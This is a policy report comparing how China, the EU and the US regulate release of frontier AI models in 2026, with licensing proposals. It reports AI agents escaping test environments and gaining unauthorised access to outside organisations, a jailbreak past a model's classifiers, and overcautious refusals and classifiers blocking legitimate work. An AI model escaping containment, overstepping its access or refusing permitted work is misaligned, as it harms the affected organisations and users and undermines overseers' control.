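The bank of questions that a chatbot should answer prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A chatbot fails if it refuses more than 15 of the 300 sampled questions.

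The company must also check each source of training data, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. It needs people's consent to train on their personal information, with some legal exceptions. After an important update, it must repeat its own safety assessment.

The model must reach the 90% mark before any filter removes its bad answers, so a company cannot rely on keyword blocking alone. But the mark is an average across all questions, so in a bank of 2,000 with 50 on each political risk, a model could give a bad answer to every question about three of those risks and still score about 92%. The refusal test would catch some of these failures. The officials' own tests matter because the company writes the questions in its bank.

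In its *Translation Snapshot*, CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, questions how closely companies will follow such standards while rushing to develop new models. The passing scores are therefore better evidence of what the government wants than of how filed models behave.

### Political content and catastrophic harm

CSET concludes that China's standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standard's requirements support this. At least 850 of the 2,000 questions must concern the first two groups of risks. The company's list of blocked keywords must have at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination.

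None of the 31 types specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. A recipe for a nerve agent would presumably count as a danger to national security or health, but a few dozen questions under such a broad heading cannot establish whether a model could help someone make the weapon. The pass mark is also unsuitable, because one bad answer in ten may be tolerable for insults but not for working instructions for a weapon.

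Chinese regulators know about these dangers. The 2024 technical document on which the standard is based told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. But it set no tests for these abilities, and the standard's own requirements do not repeat the warning. A government framework for AI safety, revised in 2025, discusses both weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance, and filing does not depend on it.

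The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore use a model internally, or sell access to it only abroad, without filing. The measures also cover foreign companies that serve users in mainland China, and the CAC can have their services blocked if they break the rules.

Publishing a model's weights does not clearly require a filing either. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface for people or for other programs. A developer that only uploads the weights offers no such service, but a company that downloads them and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file. This is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent catastrophic harm, but it matters much less if the aim is to control what people in China read. Others can also retrain a published model so that it would no longer pass the political tests.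 In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer political questions that the original avoided.

### The EU's duties without a permit

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets a company put any general-purpose model on the European market without permission, whereas an engineered crop needs a scientific opinion and a vote. The company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of some free open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

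Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The main trigger is size. Under *Article 51* of the act, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers estimate this number by multiplying three figures:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while one with 400 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it. The European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a smaller model it considers equally capable.

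Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before the model exists. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply, but the developer can still release the model.

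*Article 55* lists those duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, as Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* notes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

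Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines how much risk it will accept. It must consider at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Before release, the developer writes a model report that describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

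The model report resembles the dossier for a new drug, but the developer does not have to wait for a decision on it before releasing the model. The developer must send the report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, by the day of release. If the developer is acting in good faith and sends a shorter version on time, it can send the full report up to 15 working days later. Millions of people may well be using the model before the AI Office reads the report.

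### What the Commission can do after release

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request for measures.

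The EU AI Act does not make developers wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, though *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the new powers as including evaluation before release. The Commission has to find a reason to act and then act quickly, which takes people. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission also has a panel of 60 outside experts who can alert it to a dangerous model.

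The power to order a recall is almost useless for an open-weight model. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 also have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

### High-risk uses

The EU AI Act requires a check before sale for certain uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. These "high-risk" uses include selecting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and helping the police assess evidence. AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery and lifts can also be high-risk.

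The provider must show through a conformity assessment that its system meets requirements on data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the system in an EU database. A private body authorised by a government checks some biometric systems and many of the physical products.

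A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for it and documented it in the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans work similarly.

A general-purpose model does not need this assessment, but a recruitment tool built from one does. The act requires the model's developer to give technical information to the company that builds the tool.

None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards were late and several governments had not appointed enforcement authorities. An amending law postponing the rules took effect only six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's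 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Agents that left the test environment

The first major dispute under the new powers concerns models that did harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

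In late August the Commission confirmed that it had sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. More than 30 developers received them, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

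*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Under Article 2(8), it "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model is placed on the market or put into service. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Huxiu calls this a structural gap because the act was written with a finished product in mind. The gap matters most in OpenAI's case because, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes, a research model that the company used only internally had the largest confirmed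 role in the attack.

Lawyers who think the act may still apply have several arguments, one of which relies on a sentence in Article 2(8) that excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did act in the real world, but neither company meant to run such a trial.

A better argument concerns how a developer uses its unreleased models. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a model comes under the act once it is part of a system put into service, even if only the developer's own staff use that system. It also argues that the separate exemption for scientific research covers only models trained and used exclusively for that purpose. On this reading, a developer that uses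 a new model to write its commercial software has already put the model into service. This argument faces two obstacles. The act refers to use within the EU, and much of this work takes place in California. Its preamble also excuses purely internal processes if they are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights.

The Commission could instead rely on the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic already have as sellers of large models. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large initial training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). Stanciuc reports that officials might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications in May but let the training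 continue. If that is true, the Commission could use it as evidence for such a case.

This argument is much stronger if the model was already on sale, or went on sale later, than if it was only ever a research tool. In the latter case, the companies seem to have the better reading of the text. No court has ruled on the question.

Article 2(8) requires laboratories to obey other laws even if the exemption applies. Huxiu observes that a person who had done what OpenAI's agent did would have committed a series of crimes. Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and worked with it to repair the damage. Criminal law also applies only after a break-in, so it would not let the AI Office inspect a test environment beforehand.

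## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a general-purpose AI model. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back the general release of one of its own. It relied on voluntary tests, private requests and a legal power designed to control exports.

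### Voluntary tests and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Its parent agency first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not make the testing public. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

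In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company shared it only with selected partners, according to The Information. The announcement alarmed officials because thieves could use such a model to find the same flaws as a bank's security team.

President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up three things:

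- **A classified benchmark.** The government measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and sets the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.
- **Early access.** A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
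- **A choice of partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order applies to models based on what they can do, whereas the EU's rules use size. Someone therefore has to test a model before anyone knows whether the order covers it, so the order lets developers consult the government while a model is still in development. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order.

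Patients gain nothing from a drug while the FDA reviews it, but a partner with early access to a model, such as a hospital or utility, can use the wait to repair its software before attackers get the model. A delay could therefore do some good even if the model passes every test, provided that partners make the repairs in time.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. This clause applies only to that section, and another section preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

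### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

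Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about it. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

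The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

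The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. The benefit of a suspension is roughly

P(misuse) × (harm possible with the jailbroken model − harm possible with other available tools)

If other tools are just as good, the second factor is close to zero, however alarming the demonstration looks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had written code to exploit one flaw and that all eight other models the company tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the shutdown was a false rejection that took a product from hundreds of millions of people without denying attackers anything. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published the evidence it acted on.

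The case for acting before the facts are clear is reasonable. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the view that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice because officials can judge the technical merits later. The government can lift a suspension, but it cannot take back an attack tool that a foreign intelligence service has already obtained. This argument is strongest in the first few days, when officials might reasonably fear that one jailbreak would lead to others. It weakens as testers have time to check.

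The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff. He had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

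Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to supply staff and computing power for the government's tests and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

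The June 12 order was closer to a recall than to a refusal of approval, since Fable had already been on sale for three days. Fable's return looked much more like approval, because the developer changed the product, a government laboratory tested it, and an official agreed to its release. Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

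### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but never to control access to an AI model.

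*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm says using these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide is unprecedented.

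It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends text and receives an answer, but not the weights. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

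The best argument for the government is that access to a model might gradually transfer the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules let a company give foreigners in the United States a program in machine-readable form, even though an engineer could, with a lot of work, figure out the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that particular answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

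The government's authority is therefore fairly clear over the model weights but doubtful over ordinary use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

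### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

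OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. The first group had 20 partners, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time (Quartz, 2026). In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI described the process to them as sharing names and getting the government's feedback.

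By OpenAI's standard, the model was not in the most dangerous category. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, its strongest version found flaws and some of the parts of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* acknowledges that the thresholds for these categories cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also says that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

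CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The model went on general sale on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The review may have improved the product, though neither side published a list of the changes.

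A White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. No law required OpenAI to wait. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited preview, the government had taken a competitor's models off the market within hours. OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a worse outcome if it refused.

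### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials presented the voluntary framework required by the June order to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes its contents from people familiar with the process and from other press reports:

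- It covers closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One source said that the framework does not clearly define either condition.
- A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and the model should be close to ready for launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
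- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review. The reviewers log access in detail, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.

The limit on employees could restrict internal deployment, which the EU's rules may not cover. But the government wants models that are nearly finished, so a developer may have used one in its own work for months before the review begins.

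Leaving out open-weight models is harder to justify on safety grounds, since a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterward. The review may omit them partly because many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for a review by American security agencies. This does not explain why American open-weight models are also left out. Some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because those models seem to have government approval.

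Secrecy drew the most criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on published questions and a detailed list of tasks might help attackers. But it could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the conditions for coverage without revealing the questions. China's filing standard similarly sets public pass marks for tests but leaves the questions to each company.

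### The accord and its auditors

By September, the main worry had shifted from what customers might do with a model to what models did inside their developers' test environments. After a series of such incidents, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page accord calls for four layers of checks at each company, including outside evaluation and independent board-level oversight.

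Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but does not specify what they might require.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

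| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

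These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. They concern how a company runs itself, so they do not add a check on each new model before release. The audits could still catch problems that a 30-day review would miss, especially during training and internal use. Whether they do depends largely on what the auditors can see and whom they tell. A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, and Boeing's employees found it hard to represent the FAA while Boeing paid and managed them.

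### How close this is to approval

Approval regulation requires mandatory tests and the power to refuse approval. The American arrangement formally has neither, but a comparison with drug review shows that the government had some of both in practice by July.

| | FDA review of a new drug | Government review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Trials and other studies required by law | A classified cyber benchmark, CAISI's tests and whatever the developer offers |
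| Standard | Substantial evidence that the drug works, with benefits that outweigh its risks | Not public |
| Power to refuse | Set out in a law on drugs | None under the June order; export controls, on disputed legal grounds |
| Time limit | A target of six or ten months after a 60-day check | Up to 30 days under the framework; none for export controls |
| Reasons and appeal | A letter listing what is missing, and a chance to try again | No published procedure; a company can negotiate or sue |

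The waits were short by the standards of other industries. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in its preview and Fable was offline for about 18, whereas clearing an AI medical device usually takes four to five months. The uncertainty did more harm than the delay. A drug company can plan around a ten-month review, but a business that had built Fable into its products had no warning that it would go offline.

The lack of a standard also makes it hard to judge whether the decisions were consistent. Anthropic has proposed a standard for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack needs and how easily other people could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first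 two. Officials might have scored it differently, but under such a standard they would have had to say where they disagreed.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. It treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request. It accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that a president can decide in secret who gets a powerful model and when, which would let him favour political allies.

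The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the informal version may be worse. An agency that Congress creates has to work within limits set by law, give public reasons tied to specific risks and allow appeals. Cato also says companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards before launch but, according to Sacks, refused to fix or withdraw the model afterwards. The case does show that taking part in voluntary tests gives a company little protection.

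Some critics saw the shutdown as retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this view, since it shows that officials also worried about a company they were not in a dispute with. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. Without a public standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the models, the timing or politics explain the difference.

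Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and its supplier of computing power, and Amazon's chief executive passed the company's report to a cabinet secretary. The public still does not know whether anyone independent checked the report before the government acted. Rasser regards this as a form of capture, whatever Amazon's motive, because one company's untested claim determined what happened to another's product. He proposes a permanent review agency with its own experts and the option of remedies milder than a shutdown.

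Five senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked for many of the missing rules in a letter on August 3 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

The senators fear that unpredictable restrictions will drive customers to Chinese models. They note that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, though share prices move for many reasons. They also cite the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, which used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help. Strict safeguards did hinder legitimate work in that case, and the classifier that helped end Fable's suspension blocks more harmless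 requests than the old one. But a developer might set its safeguards too strictly without any pressure from the government.

Defenders of the arrangement have a point about speed. The government had no statute written for frontier models, and Mayer Brown notes that using existing tools does not prevent it from writing more precise controls later. A security agency can also examine classified threats that officials could not discuss in a public hearing. These are good reasons for an emergency power and for keeping some evidence secret, but they do not explain why companies outside the August meeting should not know which models the framework covers.

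Many critics want Congress to act, although they disagree about how much power the government should have. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Members of Congress have since proposed several such processes.

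## Proposals to license frontier AI models

The idea of a federal agency that approves AI before release is about ten years old. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that courts would be bad at handling harm caused by software that learns, because victims would struggle to show how a program nobody fully understands had injured them. The agency he proposed would sort programs on a scale from those that follow fixed instructions to those that can improve themselves. It would set standards for many programs but require approval before sale only for the most opaque and dangerous ones.

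ChatGPT's success led Congress to consider licensing. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus called for a safety review before any wide release. People often call both proposals licensing, but Altman's would permit a developer to work on powerful models, while Marcus's would assess each product. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that was closer to Altman's proposal. Companies developing models like GPT-4 would need a licence from an independent body, and would have to test their models before release and report harmful incidents to keep it.

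*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. The argument for licensing development is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, before any regulator has seen the model. The paper presents licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards, suited to the riskiest activities. It warns that licensing could slow innovation and protect established companies.

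Support for licensing has varied over time. In 2025 Altman told senators that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for approval before release.

### Two designs for the gates

*Safe before Sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposes a regulator based on the FDA. The regulator would follow an AI model throughout its life and set "approval gates", which the developer could pass only by showing that the model was safe enough. Outside auditors would do some of the testing, but the regulator would examine the most important evidence itself. It would hire the auditors with compulsory fees from the industry, so they would not depend on the goodwill of the companies they were checking. Scrutiny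 would continue after release and extend to products that other companies build on the model.

*Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's 2024 report, proposes an approval system for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would monitor the model afterwards. The first approval would resemble a building permit more than a drug approval, because no finished model would exist yet and the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and perhaps its results with smaller models.

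Salvador names five difficulties:

- Developers may deploy a model without permission.
- Someone has to define when a model is ready for deployment.
- Experiments on models have to be reliable.
- Harmless models need a way out before the full process.
- The whole procedure has to stay affordable.

Requiring approval before training helps most with unauthorised deployment. An unapproved drug has to be manufactured and shipped, but a developer can run an unapproved model on its own servers with no visible sign. A regulator that has approved the training run at least knows that the model exists.

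### What the bills would do

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

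The Senate bill covered in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) would ban a model's release only until its developer takes part in the bill's programme and hands over what the department requests, which can include the weights. Nextgov describes the bill as barring a system from sale until it meets safety criteria, but a bad test result would not stop the release. The bill therefore makes tests mandatory, as approval regulation does, but doesn't include the power to refuse approval.

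Instead, the department would have to use the results to write a plan for Congress that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, notes that the plan is due within 360 days and that its options include nationalisation. Testing before licensing makes some sense because a licence needs a standard and the tests might help officials write one. But developers could release many models before Congress acted on the plan.

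The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LawAI, a legal research institute, advised against passing that draft but thought a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode less state law and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

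The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but a developer's duties depend on its size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" one, with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must have a private verifier judge whether its precautions are adequate. Because a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue conditions, a laboratory with no product could spend $10 billion on a model and fall into neither group.

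The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them back under the rules. The European Commission, by contrast, can extend its rules to smaller models on its own.

The bill sets a standard like the one for drugs, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. A verifier would therefore have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

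Harm counts towards that risk only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve a weapon, a crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. If a model helped a thousand thieves steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would qualify.

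Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two bills that appeared around the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

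The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal deployment and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does.

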